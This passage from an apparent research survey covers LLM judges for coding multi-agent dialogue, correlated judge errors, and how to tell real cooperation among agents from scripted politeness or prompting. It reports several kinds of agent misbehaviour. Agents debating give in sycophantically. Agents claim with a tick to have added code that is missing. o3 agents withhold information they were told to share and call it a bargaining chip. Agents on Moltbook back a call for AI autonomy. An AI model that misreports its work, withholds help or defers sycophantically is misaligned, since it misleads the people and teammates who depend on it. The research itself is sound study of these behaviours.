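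Studies of coding agents show a similar pattern. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which tests whether coding agents overstep their limits, compared three models' judgments with the majority vote of three people on 200 cases. The models agreed well with people on whether an agent had read a particular kind of file or used too many resources. They struggled to judge whether an agent had followed its instructions, because this required tracking every action through a long log and working out the combined result.

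By contrast, *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) used a model mostly to label the purpose of individual actions. Three people checked 15,610 labels, nearly all of this kind, and their agreement with the model averaged a kappa of .93.

Choudhury and colleagues report the most encouraging result for research on help. Two of the researchers read the raw transcripts of 50 tasks and agreed on final labels without looking at the judge's. The judge's labels matched theirs with a kappa of .92 on whether the requesting agent had asked the other directly, and .83 on whether a favour was solicited or volunteered. The second distinction is close to the one a study of unsolicited help needs, and agreement on it was good. But the sample was small, and only the tasks in which an agent did a favour could test that label. Coding would probably be harder on a message board with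 five agents and requests addressed to everyone.

### Refining the prompt until it fits

Researchers revise a judge's prompt when its labels differ from a person's. Chen and colleagues automated this for their tutoring conversations. A coding agent ran the judge on 80 sessions that people had labelled, looked at the disagreements and rewrote the prompt, repeating these steps about ten times. Three different agents did this separately. The researchers then repeated the process four times, each time dividing the sessions differently into 60 for improving the prompt and 20 for testing it.

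| Agent that revised the prompt | Kappa on the sessions it worked with | Mean kappa on held-out sessions | Range over four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | .93 | .78 | .61 to .88 |
| Claude Code | .91 | .76 | .66 to .84 |
| Gemini | .93 | .72 | .63 to .88 |

Much of the apparent success was therefore overfitting. The agents had written rules that suited those 80 sessions but worked less well on others. The unrevised prompt scored about .70 on held-out sessions, so revision probably helped a little. The gain is uncertain, though, because the tests used only 20 sessions each.

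Over all three questions combined, the judge's best held-out result was .78, while agreement between the human coders was .89. Chen and colleagues write that the judge matches the human coders, but the human figure they use, also .78, is for a single question, what the student wanted.

Individual revisions could also make the results worse. In an earlier trial, an agent noticed that the judge misread requests to "prove this", and added a rule that such requests show a wish to understand. The judge then applied the rule to "prove 2+2=4 for me", and kappa fell from .77 to .71. In another case, an agent shortened the prompt to save money, and the program could read the judge's answers for only 7 of the 80 sessions, so researchers should count missing labels before they look at kappa.

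### When models discuss their labels

Human coders often discuss their disagreements. Kim and Mitchell (2026), in *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus*, tested the same approach with two copies of GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model. The copies coded material from lessons, medical abstracts, human rights cases and interviews about music. Each copy first coded everything alone, marking each code as present, absent or undecidable. The two then debated their conflicts for up to three rounds, wrote a new rule whenever they agreed, and coded everything again.

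The two copies agreed with each other at a kappa above .85 for every label, but their F1 against the human labels ranged from .31 to .89 and averaged .68. Reporting only the agreement between the copies would have made the coding look excellent even for the labels they got mostly wrong.

The copies were courteous in their discussions. They used softening phrases such as "I appreciate Coder 2's reevaluation" and often acknowledged the other's view before disagreeing. Unlike human coders, they rarely asked each other for clarification. In a few discussions, one copy quickly accepted the other's reading and they agreed on the wrong label. Coding was more accurate after longer discussions and after discussions that left more conflicts unresolved. Kim and Mitchell think that arguing over borderline cases helped clarify the limits of a code. However, the relationship was weak and the researchers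 did not vary how much the pairs argued, so the result does not show that more argument would improve the labels.

Models also converge when they invent the codes themselves. In *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation*, Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer (2025) simulated 7,500 discussions in which two, three or five models proposed short labels for online comments and revised them over one to five rounds. The models' wording grew more alike, and they used more words like "clearly" and fewer like "perhaps".

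In one discussion, the first proposals included "Criticizing Enabling Culture", "Compassionate Condemnation" and "Misguided Compassion". All five models settled on "Exasperated Urban Compassion Fatigue & Policy Critique", which loses some of these distinctions. In another, the shared label was clearer than most of the originals. The researchers had no human labels for comparison, so they could not measure how often convergence improved the codes. But they had deliberately picked comments on which people disagreed, which is a reason to doubt a confident consensus among the models.

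It is therefore safer to save each model's labels before any discussion and calculate agreement from those. A person can then decide the disputed cases, or at least read the debate about them.

### Why two judges make the same mistake

Kim and Mitchell point out that two copies of one model share their training and are likely to share their errors. Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. On 1,000 pairs of sentences, the average correlation between two models' errors was .391. Kohli converts this into a number of independent votes:

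independent votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × .391) ≈ 2.2

The same formula gives 2 / 1.391, or about 1.4, for two judges. The nine models voting together were right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong about one time in eleven, though people also disagreed on many of the pairs. The correlation will differ for other tasks, but researchers should not assume that adding a second judge doubles the evidence.

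Newer models have the same problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared several judges on seven sets of essays, answers and conversations that people had rated on scales. On all seven, the judges agreed with one another more than with the people. One judge, Jev, is a classifier that gives probabilities and writes no reasoning. When Jev was confident and wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. If their errors had been independent, they would have done so about 50% of the time.

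The instructions may have caused some of these shared errors. The human raters worked from each dataset's original guidelines, while the judges read the researchers' version of the criteria. If the human raters followed an unwritten convention, every judge would miss it in the same way. Adding the convention to the codebook might then help more than adding another model.

Judges may also share mistakes with the agents they label. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models used to grade answers overrated weaker models, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves. A judge that treated all negative temperatures as faulty would count B's bad advice in the Lapland transcript as a correction, and a second judge might do the same.

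The study links this to the concern that judges favour answers from their own model family. Removing an agent's name does not prevent this favouritism, because the agent's style remains. It is better to choose judges from families that do not appear in the transcripts, as El Kandoussi did, and to check their error rates separately for each model they label.

Shared errors also raise kappa. In the earlier example, two coders with independent mistakes had a kappa of about .35. If half of each judge's 20 or so false marks came instead from a shared misunderstanding, such as treating "happy to help" as an act of help, kappa would rise to about .63, although the judges would be no more accurate. Ten of the roughly 23 cases that both judges marked would be false.

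### What people still have to check

At least two people should code the test sample separately, without seeing the judge's labels. The judge's agreement with them can then be compared with their agreement with each other. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, two people labelled each of 90 cases. Kappa was .76 between people and .71 between people and the judge, so the judge agreed with people nearly as much as they agreed with each other.

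It is not enough for a language model to match human coders if the coders disagree with each other. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) studied whether models give in when challenged. One person labelled 152 cases, and a second labelled 30 of the same ones. On those 30, kappa was .395 between the two people and .405 to .469 between people and the language model judge. The judge did as well as a human coder, but a code with so little human agreement needs a clearer definition before anyone applies it to thousands of messages.

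The judge's agreement score also depends on whether researchers compare it with single people or with a majority vote, which is easier to agree with because it cancels some individual mistakes. In *The Collaboration Tax*, the judge reached .707 on grounding against the majority of four experts, although the experts agreed with one another least on this code. This does not necessarily mean that the judge was better than a single expert.

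*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) offers a formal rule that avoids this mismatch. The rule is to leave out one human coder at a time and check whether the model agrees with the remaining coders about as well as the omitted coder does, with a small allowance because the model is cheaper. If the model passes for at least half of the coders, researchers can justify using its labels. *AltRA-Test* (2026) extends the rule to studies in which different people label different items. It found that the result depends more on the material than on the choice of judge, so a judge that passed on tutoring sessions needs a new test on agents' messages. Neither test can detect a mistake that the model shares with the human coders.

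A language model's measured agreement with people can vary greatly depending on which people are chosen. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with those of two groups. The correlations were .43 to .61 with three experts, but only .03 to .07 with five crowdworkers. For agents that write software, the human coders should include someone who can tell whether a repair works.

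Labelling a random sample is mostly wasted effort when a code is rare. El Kandoussi's judges found 166 responses to the missing agent, and a person could have read all of them in the time it took to label 609 random messages. They would also need to read a sample of unmarked messages to look for responses that the judges missed. If 600 of those contained none, the true share could still be as high as 0.5%, or nearly 70 missed responses in the whole collection. Messages that only one judge marked are a good place to look first. The sample should include every model and condition, and exclude transcripts that the researchers used to improve the prompt.

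Labels with good average agreement can still lead to a wrong conclusion. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from social science with many combinations of models and prompts, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even with highly capable models, the labels led to a wrong statistical conclusion in 31 to 50% of cases. Small changes to the set-up could reverse a finding, so researchers should settle on the model, the prompt and either intersection or union before they see any results.

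A model's labels are sufficient on their own when a short passage is enough to determine the code, human coders agree on it, and the model does about as well as they do on new transcripts from every condition. Labels for the type of action an agent took often meet this standard, and flags for proposals that name an agent and a job might too. For unsolicited help and error correction, it is better to use the model to find candidates and have people who can read the log decide which ones count.

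## How can cooperation be told from scripted politeness?

To tell cooperation from scripted politeness, a coder has to compare what agents write with what they do and with the results. Thanks, praise and agreement are weak evidence by themselves, because language models produce them whether or not they then help.

### Why agents write so politely

Linguists often explain politeness in terms of face, a person's public self-image. Brown and Levinson (1987), in *Politeness*, described close parallels between languages in how people phrase polite remarks. According to HEC Paris' summary of their theory, *Supports politeness and face saving* (2023), people want others to like and approve of them (positive face) and to leave them free to act (negative face). A request threatens negative face because it imposes on the listener, while criticism threatens positive face, so speakers soften both. In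 the invented Lapland transcript, B softens a request by asking "Could you take the duplicates?", and C shows approval with "Great plan, team!"

People are often polite because they want to get on with someone, so their politeness is some evidence of goodwill. A language model may use the same words because its training rewarded them. Developers commonly train chatbots on people's judgments of which reply is better. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) cites work by Sharma and colleagues that traces excessive agreement partly to these judgments, which favour replies that sound agreeable. People comparing two replies can see which is friendlier, but usually can't see whether the model would keep a promise. Such training could therefore make offers more common without making agents more likely to carry them out.

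*Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) found that human evaluators preferred the models' polite phrasing to people's, although the models used politeness strategies differently. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models trained mainly on English tend to apply English-speaking norms in other languages. Coders who work in several languages may therefore need separate rules for each language on what counts as warm or curt.

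Prompts can also script messages. In CooperBench, Khatua and colleagues told each agent it must send its partner a final message about what it had implemented. A cheerful report of finished work therefore shows that the agent followed an instruction, and whoever codes the dialogue still has to check the work.

### Agreement between agents

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it agrees too readily, at the expense of accuracy. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy between agents that debated multiple-choice questions for five rounds in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*. They looked at debates that began with a disagreement in which at least one agent was right. With two agents and no judge, 55% to 86% of these debates failed to end with both agents right, depending on the models and questions. With three agents, the range was 27% to 52%.

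These figures don't measure how often agents gave in, because they include debates that ended in disagreement. Yao and colleagues therefore measured how often an agent abandoned a right answer, and had GPT-5 mini score how far each agent merely echoed its peers. The two measures were very closely correlated (.90), but part of this correlation is built in, because GPT-5 mini was instructed to look for agents that changed their responses to match others.

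Yao and colleagues also used prompts to set each agent's agreeableness on an eight-point scale, from "troublemaker" to "peacemaker". On one set of questions, pairs of Qwen agents did worst when both were peacemakers, but accuracy ranged only from 82.0% to 83.9%. Large differences in prompted agreeableness therefore had little effect on accuracy in this experiment.

Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues (2026), in *MT-PingEval*, distinguished polite wording from actual deference. Two agents each privately saw a board from the same chess game and had to work out which board came earlier. In one conversation, Alice told Bob that the position he gave for his black bishop was impossible because her white bishop was on that square. Bob apologised, wrote that he had misspoken, and then gave the same position again. He was right to repeat it, because the boards showed different moments in the game and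 both positions were possible. A coder who took the apology as an admission of error would record a correction even though Bob's original statement was right.

Apologies appeared in about a fifth of the eight-turn chess conversations between Gemini 2.5 Pro agents. Across all the models that played, a language model judge found uncritical agreement or acceptance of a false premise in 16 to 20% of conversations. Success rates varied far more, from about chance to over 90%, so the frequency of such agreement gave little indication of how well a pair would do.

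Gemini agents were much more likely to accept a partner's suggested answer when it was right. But Pro agents still accepted wrong suggestions about as often as chance would predict, and Flash agents did so more often. Eisenstein and colleagues' conclusion that the agents judged each other's suggestions critically is therefore only partly true.

Longer runs may make the problem worse. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models became more sycophantic when they had more turns and more feedback. Pressure towards a false answer lowered their accuracy by 6.3 percentage points on average. The study tested single agents, but agents in a long conversation with each other have similar opportunities to give in.

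Sycophancy does not explain every case of agents sounding alike. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) altered the models' internal activity to make them less likely to echo a stated opinion, but the agents' talk still converged in groups. Coders should therefore be equally cautious about labeling similar wording as sycophancy or cooperation.

### Assent is hard to code in human dialogue too

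In Di Eugenio and colleagues' furniture-buying conversations, one person describes a yellow sofa for 350 and then writes "yours sounds good" about the partner's blue one. Because the two share a budget, this amounts to deciding to buy the blue sofa. In a different conversation, the same words might be only a compliment. The coders' agreement on accepting and rejecting proposals was only .54 (kappa), and Core and Allen had reached .43 with the general manual. Di Eugenio and colleagues described this as an apparent impasse, because a computer could hardly be expected to recognise agreement if people couldn't.

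They instead relied on labels that the coders could apply more consistently, such as whether an utterance proposed a specific purchase or committed the speaker to one. They found 15 clear proposals that received no explicit commitment. The participants had committed to nine of these indirectly and answered four with a counter-proposal, which left two without any response. About a fifth of commitments only reconfirmed an earlier one. Simply counting remarks that express assent would therefore miss some agreements and count others twice.

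### Three tests for a message

For each promise, offer or piece of advice between agents, the coder can ask whether the agent did what it promised, whether the recipient used it, and whether the result would have been different without the message. The table applies these questions to the Lapland transcript.

| Message | Was the promised act done? | Did the recipient use it? | Would the result differ without the message? |
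|---|---|---|---|
| A and B exchange jobs (lines 2 and 3) | Yes | Yes, in the shared script | Yes, each would probably have done the other's job |
| C praises the plan and accepts its job (4a) | Yes | Yes, in the shared script | Probably not, if C would have followed A's plan anyway |
| C offers to test everybody's code (4b) | No | There was nothing to use | Only if a teammate relied on the offer |
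| A tells B about the repair (6) | Yes, before A wrote the message | Yes, B reuses the check | Partly: the crash would still stop, but B might not reuse the check |
| B thanks A (7a) | No promise | Nothing to use | Probably not |
| B tells C to delete negative temperatures (7b) | No promise | Yes | Yes, C would probably have kept the good data |

C used B's advice, which made the result worse. A's edit stopped the crash and A's message spread the solution, so the act and the message need separate answers.

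The hardest question is whether the result would have differed without the message, because a transcript contains only what happened. Researchers can answer it by replaying the run from just before the message, many times with it and many times without it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* cites earlier work by Lowe and colleagues in support of such interventions, which are a more reliable test than correlations of whether messages change the listener's behaviour.

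Suppose researchers replay the Lapland run 20 times with C's offer to write tests and 20 times without it. Another agent writes tests in 3 of the runs with the offer and 12 of the runs without it. A gap this large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. C's friendly offer would then have made the script less well tested, because the other agents left the job to C.

Deleting a message also changes the length and layout of what the recipient reads, which might affect its behaviour. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a study of debates, used controls without meaningful content to separate these effects from the effects of what peers wrote. In the Lapland replays, researchers could replace C's offer with a neutral sentence of the same length.

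Khatua and colleagues ran a cruder version of the same test in CooperBench by removing the whole message channel. The final success rate hardly changed, but some messages may still have been useful, because harmful ones could have cancelled out their effect.

### Crossing words with deeds

A four-cell table keeps tone and conduct apart.

| | The agent does the work | The agent does not do the work |
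|---|---|---|
| Warm words | C praises the plan and handles the missing readings | C offers to write everybody's tests and writes none |
| Curt words or none | A tells B that its code crashed, and repairs it | A and B never mention tests and write none |

Both cells in the column for completed work can count as cooperation, including A's curt repair, but C's kind-sounding offer of tests does not.

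Researchers can use the same table to check whether warm words predict help. Suppose agents have 200 opportunities to help and write warmly on 100 of them. If they help on 30 of those occasions and on 30 of the others, their tone doesn't predict whether they help. Researchers who counted warm messages as help would report 100 cases, of which 70 would be false, and would miss 30 of the 60 real ones.

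To fill in all four cells, researchers must use the log to list the opportunities to help, such as each fault in a teammate's code and each job that nobody has taken. If they start from the messages, they will find the broken offers but miss silent repairs and silent inaction. It would also help if the people judging the work did not see the messages, since a friendly report could make a mediocre repair look better.

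Praise without action can be very common among agents with no shared task. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) describes a post on Moltbook, an online community of agents, that called for AI autonomy. Other agents praised it, and some urged readers to "join our cause". A coder using Bales's categories would find a good deal of solidarity and agreement there, but could count it as cooperation only after finding something that one agent then did for another.

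### Broken promises between programmers

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed CooperBench runs by hand and attributed 16 of them (32%) to broken commitments. With a sample of this size, the true share among failed runs could plausibly be between 21% and 46%. The study gives no figure for agreement between coders on these causes.

The category also includes cases where nobody broke a definite promise but agents failed to set up an agreement that the partner could check. Because all 50 runs had failed, the figure does not show how often agents break promises in general. Successful runs may also contain broken promises that did not affect the outcome.

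In one example, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 of a file and later reported, with a tick, that it had done so, but the check was missing from the merged program. In another, an agent said it had added two parameters to a function, but only one was there after the merge, and the tests failed.

A coder should check the agent's own copy of the code before calling this a broken promise. In a different run, one agent wrote the functions it had described, but its partner restructured the same part of the file, and the merge dropped the functions without reporting a conflict. Someone who checked only the merged program would have wrongly concluded that the agent had broken its promise.

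The partner could not have checked these claims either, because each agent worked on a separate copy. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents paste the changed lines into their messages. This would also make coding the dialogue easier, since a coder who read "I've added the check" could compare the pasted lines against the file.

### Unwilling or unable?

An agent that does not help may be unable to, or it may be able to but choose not to. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, a study from April 2026, separated these cases by automating one half of an exchange at a time. Ten copies of a model worked for 20 rounds in a simulated company. Each agent always had two tasks, each requiring four of 100 pieces of information spread among the agents. A public directory listed who had what. Asking and sending were free, and senders kept copies of what they sent. The prompt told the agents to cooperate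 and maximise total revenue, so the study is not evidence about spontaneous help.

In one condition, software made all the requests and the agents decided whether to answer them. In another, software answered every request truthfully, so the agents only had to ask for what they needed and submit finished tasks. The table shows completed tasks as a percentage of the number completed by a simple program that asked, sent and submitted as soon as it could.

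| Model | Agents do everything | Software asks | Software answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

Agents running o3 did nearly as well as the program when software answered the requests, so they were evidently able to ask and submit. They reached only 15% when software made the requests and they had to answer. Agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, mostly sent what others requested but did badly when they had to make the requests themselves.

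*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* treats the low figures for o3, o3-mini and GPT-5 mini as direct evidence of withholding, but withholding is probably only part of the explanation. When software made the requests, o3's agents submitted just 43% of the tasks for which they already had every piece, compared with all of them when software answered the requests. Agents running o3-mini also completed far fewer tasks when software made the requests than when they did everything themselves, which unwillingness alone would not explain. Perhaps the volume of automatic requests distracted them from their own tasks.

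o3's agents certainly withheld some information, since they answered only 62% of the automatic requests truthfully. Even moderate withholding can do a lot of damage, because an agent that needs four pieces from others, and gets each one 62% of the time, gets all four at the first attempt only about 15% of the time.

The study also tried paying the sender a bonus for each piece of information, worth a tenth of a completed task. Agents running o3 then finished almost three times as many tasks. A bonus doesn't add skill, so this supports the idea that they could have shared more all along. But a prompt that spelled out the best procedure also raised their output by 83%, and it helped GPT-5 mini's agents more than the bonus did. Some agents may not have realised that cooperating meant sending information straight away.

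The same approach would work for C's broken promise in the Lapland transcript. Researchers could ask C to write the tests in a separate run. If C did so easily, it probably didn't omit them because it was unable to write them, though it might have forgotten or run out of time.

### What an agent's reasoning can show

A lack of selfish reasoning is poor evidence that an agent will cooperate. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* searched 8,807 private thoughts for phrases about withholding information, bargaining or putting one's own tasks first. It found them in 39% of o3's thoughts, including one that described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip". Only 0.1% of o3-mini's thoughts contained such phrases, yet its agents did almost as badly as o3's when software made the requests.

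The search could also produce false alarms, because it matched words regardless of context. It counted "leverage" as a sign of withholding, but an agent might write that it would leverage the directory to help a teammate.

The study describes the thoughts as coming before the agents chose their actions, but the sample answer in the prompt lists the actions first. Agents that followed this order wrote down their actions before their reasons. The study also acknowledges that the thoughts may rationalise choices that something else determined.

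Reasoning is more useful as evidence of what an agent had noticed. If C never mentions the tests again in its reasoning after the offer, it may have lost track of them. If C plans in its reasoning to skip them, the coder has better grounds for calling the offer insincere, especially if C does the same in other runs.

### What would make cooperation genuine?

"Genuine" might mean useful. On this view, A's repair is genuine cooperation because it made B's code work, regardless of why A made it. This is the easiest standard to apply, and often the one that matters to people who rely on the result. But it also counts accidents as cooperation, such as when an agent reformats a shared file and happens to remove a teammate's bug.

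A stricter standard requires the agent to respond to its partner's needs. This rules out accidents and agents that publish everything whether or not anyone can use it. But people can respond closely to each other without acting together. In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Bratman (2022) gives the example of strangers on a crowded pavement who adjust their steps to avoid colliding. Agents that keep out of one another's files may be doing much the same.

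The philosopher Bratman thinks that a shared intention makes the difference. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, lists three features of Bratman's 1992 account: the partners respond to each other, and they are committed both to the joint activity and to supporting each other in it. In Bratman's 2022 version, two people share an intention to travel to Boston if each intends that they travel together, partly through the other's intention and through plans that fit together. Each will keep to this intention as long as the other does, and each can know all this about the other. Since each wants the joint trip to succeed, each has reason to help if the other struggles with the luggage.

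Salomone-Sehr objects in *Cooperation* that shared intentions are neither necessary nor sufficient for cooperation. Workers on an assembly line can cooperate by doing their own jobs, even if they don't care about the firm's profits or don't know what their part is for. Two people can also share an intention while one coerces or exploits the other, which is not cooperation. Salomone-Sehr proposes that people cooperate when they coordinate their activities without undermining anyone's agency. The assembly line is a good reason not to require a shared intention before calling agents' conduct cooperative, though it does not refute Bratman's 2022 account, which gives sufficient conditions for acting together and leaves open whether they are necessary.

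The three standards need different evidence, as A's repair of B's code illustrates.

| Meaning of "genuine" | A's repair qualifies if | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Useful conduct | It made the script work better | The log of a single run |
| Responsiveness | A made it because B's code needed it | Replays in which B's code already works, or B fixes it first |
| Shared intention | A made it to further a plan that A and B intend to carry out together | Behaviour in many situations, which would still leave room for doubt |

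If A adds the same check in every replay, even when B's code already works, A is probably acting out of habit. If A adds it only when the code crashes and B has not fixed it, that is good evidence that A is responding to B's need.

Transcripts can also provide some evidence of a shared intention, because Bratman defines it by what it does and allows much of its content to be tacit. Researchers could check whether agents revise their plans when a partner's plan changes, help with problems that nobody foresaw, and give up the joint task if the partner abandons it. But a model that had learned to imitate human teamwork might also do all of this. Further coding of the dialogue would not settle the philosophical question of whether such an agent has the intention or only behaves as if it does.

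## How can it be shown that nobody told the agents to cooperate?

To show that nobody told the agents to cooperate, researchers have to publish everything the agents read, then remove one at a time the parts that might have led them to cooperate. This can test the influence of anything in the prompt or the tools, but not the effects of training, which stay in the model whatever the prompt.

### Where cooperation can come from

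An experiment can push agents towards cooperation in at least six ways. The table lists them roughly from the most obvious to the hardest to remove.

| Source | Example | Can the researcher remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to cooperate | "You must cooperate with other players" | Yes |
| Assigned role | One agent plans and another reviews | Yes, by giving every agent the same prompt |
| Mention of teammates | "help your group" | Yes, if the task makes sense without it |
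| Tool that invites messages | A message board | Yes, but the agents then need some other channel |
| Ordinary phrase with side effects | "check your workspace again before submitting" | Yes, once somebody has noticed it |
| Training | Rewards for helpful answers | Only by using a differently trained model |

Eichhorn and colleagues removed most of these. But every prompt still told agents to "explore the entire /task workspace, including all subdirectories", and this ordinary instruction led them to the unannounced folder with the fictitious agent's note. Of 150 agents running GPT-6 Luna, 149 found the note, though none replied. The experiment therefore shows how agents respond to a request they happen to find, not whether they would look for other agents by themselves.

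A small difference in results between two prompts may also be noise. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) compared configurations that should have been equivalent and found a gap of about five percentage points, with margins of error of up to about 15 points. One comparison found an 18-point gap that did not recur in a second set of runs. If agents help in 40% of runs with a certain phrase and 35% without it, the phrase may have had no effect.

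### Prompts that ask agents to talk

In *Shall We Team Up*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2024) looked for "spontaneous cooperation" among agents with competing goals, and deliberately avoided suggesting cooperation in their main prompts. In one scenario, 24 agents running GPT-4 each chose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to two-thirds of the average won. The agents' choices became more alike after they discussed the game. In another scenario, two firms set prices for the same product. Prices settled near 7 when the firms could not talk. When they could, prices settled near 8, which maximises their joint profit. When the researchers cut off the conversation after 400 rounds, prices settled between 7 and 8.

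The price experiment is good evidence that the conversation mattered, but weaker evidence that the agents began cooperating unprompted, because the prompts mentioned the other players and asked for messages. In the number game, each agent was told that it would "discuss the game with other players" and that it was its turn to share its thoughts in one sentence. A coder who counted messages would only be measuring whether agents followed instructions. The content of the messages is more informative, since the prompts left the topic open. But under the rules of the number game, agents gave up nothing by agreeing. If all 24 chose the same number, they all won, and every winner received the full 100 credits.

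When the researchers also told the agents to cooperate, all of them chose the same number after a single round of discussion. Agents told to be uncooperative made much more varied choices. Wu, Peng and colleagues conclude from these comparisons that hidden guidance had little effect on their main experiment. However, the comparisons only show that the main prompt influenced agents less strongly than a direct order, and a mild hint would also have produced a result between the two extremes.

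In *Explicit Cooperation Shapes Human-Like Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation*, Jiang and Akçakır (2025) simulated negotiations in which each side had an alternative if the talks failed. Success rates were 50 to 80% lower without explicit instructions to cooperate, while agreeable personalities had only a marginal effect. Experiments with instructed agents are therefore poor evidence of what agents would do unasked. Agents don't always need an instruction, however, since Eichhorn and colleagues' agents shared data without one.

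### Why a new prompt can't rule out training

Wu, Peng and colleagues define spontaneous cooperation to exclude cooperation that comes from a model's training. Their experiments can't rule out the effect of training, as the researchers partly acknowledge, because they used the same trained model with every version of the prompt. Suppose agents share data in 80% of runs with an instruction and 60% without it. The instruction accounts for 20 percentage points, but the other 60 could come from training on human teamwork, from rewards for being helpful, or from the agents working out that sharing would benefit them. Changing the prompt can't separate these explanations.

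Some researchers deliberately train models to cooperate. *s³* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to make groups of agents better at pooling information. A model trained this way might share its results even if its prompt didn't mention other agents.

To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to give the same prompts to versions of a model with and without that training. This is sometimes possible with open-weight models, but for most commercial models only the developer has both versions. Even a model with no special training has learned from a great deal of human writing about cooperation. A claim that cooperation was emergent is therefore best read as a claim about the instructions in a particular experiment.

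### Two halves of one calculation

In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson and colleagues went further in removing hints. They gave four copies of a model short arithmetic tasks and a store in which an agent can save a value under a name. The prompts described the store as "a persistent key/value store attached to this workspace", meant to save the agent from repeating work. All four agents used the same store, but the prompts did not mention other agents, messages or sharing.

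Two of the agents had tasks they could complete alone. The other two each had half of a calculation. In one run, an agent had to add up the digits of 861298, which gives C_B = 34, and multiply this by C_A, which it did not have. Its partner had to add up the digits of 659838, which gives C_A = 39, and multiply this by C_B. The correct answer for both was therefore 34 × 39 = 1,326. Each agent looked in the store, found it empty and saved its own half. They then looked again, read each other's halves and submitted 1,326.

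The researchers call one run with four agents a world, and count it as a joint success if the two agents that each hold half of a calculation both submit the right answer. In the main runs, GPT-6 Astra achieved this in 48 of 50 worlds, GPT-5.4 in 34 of 50 and Claude Sonnet 5 in none of 50.

In an extension, the researchers gave each agent a private store without changing the prompt. Separately, they removed the clause "check your workspace again before submitting". Each cell in the table gives the number of worlds out of 50 for GPT-6 Astra, first in the original software and then in a version that a second researcher built independently.

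| Store | Clause about checking again | An agent read another's entry | Joint success | An agent with half a calculation saved something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Included | 50, 50 | 49, 47 | 50, 50 |
| Shared | Removed | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 28, 23 |
| Private | Included | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 50, 50 |
| Private | Removed | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 27, 20 |

The zeros for the private store confirm that the information travelled through the store and did not leak through the prompts or the software. They were expected, because an agent that couldn't see its partner's half could only have guessed the answer.

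The effect of the clause is more surprising, because it seems to be only an instruction to work carefully, yet it made the difference between almost complete success and almost complete failure. All the agents with half a calculation looked in the store at the start, when it was empty, and their partners typically saved something one step later. With the clause, 99 of 100 such agents in the original software looked again after their partner had saved its half, and all 99 read it. Without the clause, none looked again, and many also stopped saving their own halves.

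The clause did not affect every model in this way. For GPT-5.4 mini, removing it cut the number of worlds in which agents read one another's entries from 33 to 11 in the original software, but had no clear effect in the second version. Claude Sonnet 5 rarely read another agent's entry with or without the clause.

Models that seemed uncooperative could use a partner's result but mostly had none to read, because the agents did not leave their own results where a partner could find them. In 100 worlds of the main study, Gemini 3.7 Flash agents with half a calculation never saved their halves. When the researchers put both halves in the store beforehand, the same model succeeded in all 50 worlds, and Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 48.

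### Signalling and listening

Abrahamsson and colleagues borrow the distinction between positive signalling and positive listening from *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019). An agent shows positive signalling if its message is statistically related to what it has observed or intends to do. Another agent shows positive listening if the message changes its beliefs or behaviour. Replaying a run with and without a message, as described earlier, tests for listening. Signalling can occur without listening, as with the unread summaries on Eichhorn and colleagues' message board. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) points out that a recipient may ignore even a very informative message that it has read.

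The definition of "signalling" requires only a statistical relation, though the term may suggest that the sender wants somebody to read the message. An agent that saves "C_A = 39" as a note to itself meets the definition. In the shared-memory study, there is strong evidence of listening, because agents used values they could not have worked out themselves, but no good evidence that any agent saved its half for somebody else.

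The study argues that the agents were probably just taking notes, since GPT-6 Astra agents saved their halves as often in a private store as in a shared one. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the agents couldn't tell which kind of store they had when they first used it. An agent that hoped another agent would read its half would have saved it in either store. A better test would tell some agents that others can read the store and tell the rest that nobody can, but this would bring back the mention of other agents that the study had deliberately removed.

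The agents' reasoning also suggests that they were taking notes. In the original main runs, 381 agents with half a calculation read another agent's entry, and only 21 of them referred to another worker, agent or process. None of the 100 GPT-6 Astra agents did. They seem to have treated C_A as a value to look up. The task made this easy by giving both agents the same names for the two halves. Agents that had to invent names might have found each other's results less often.

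### Accidental reads

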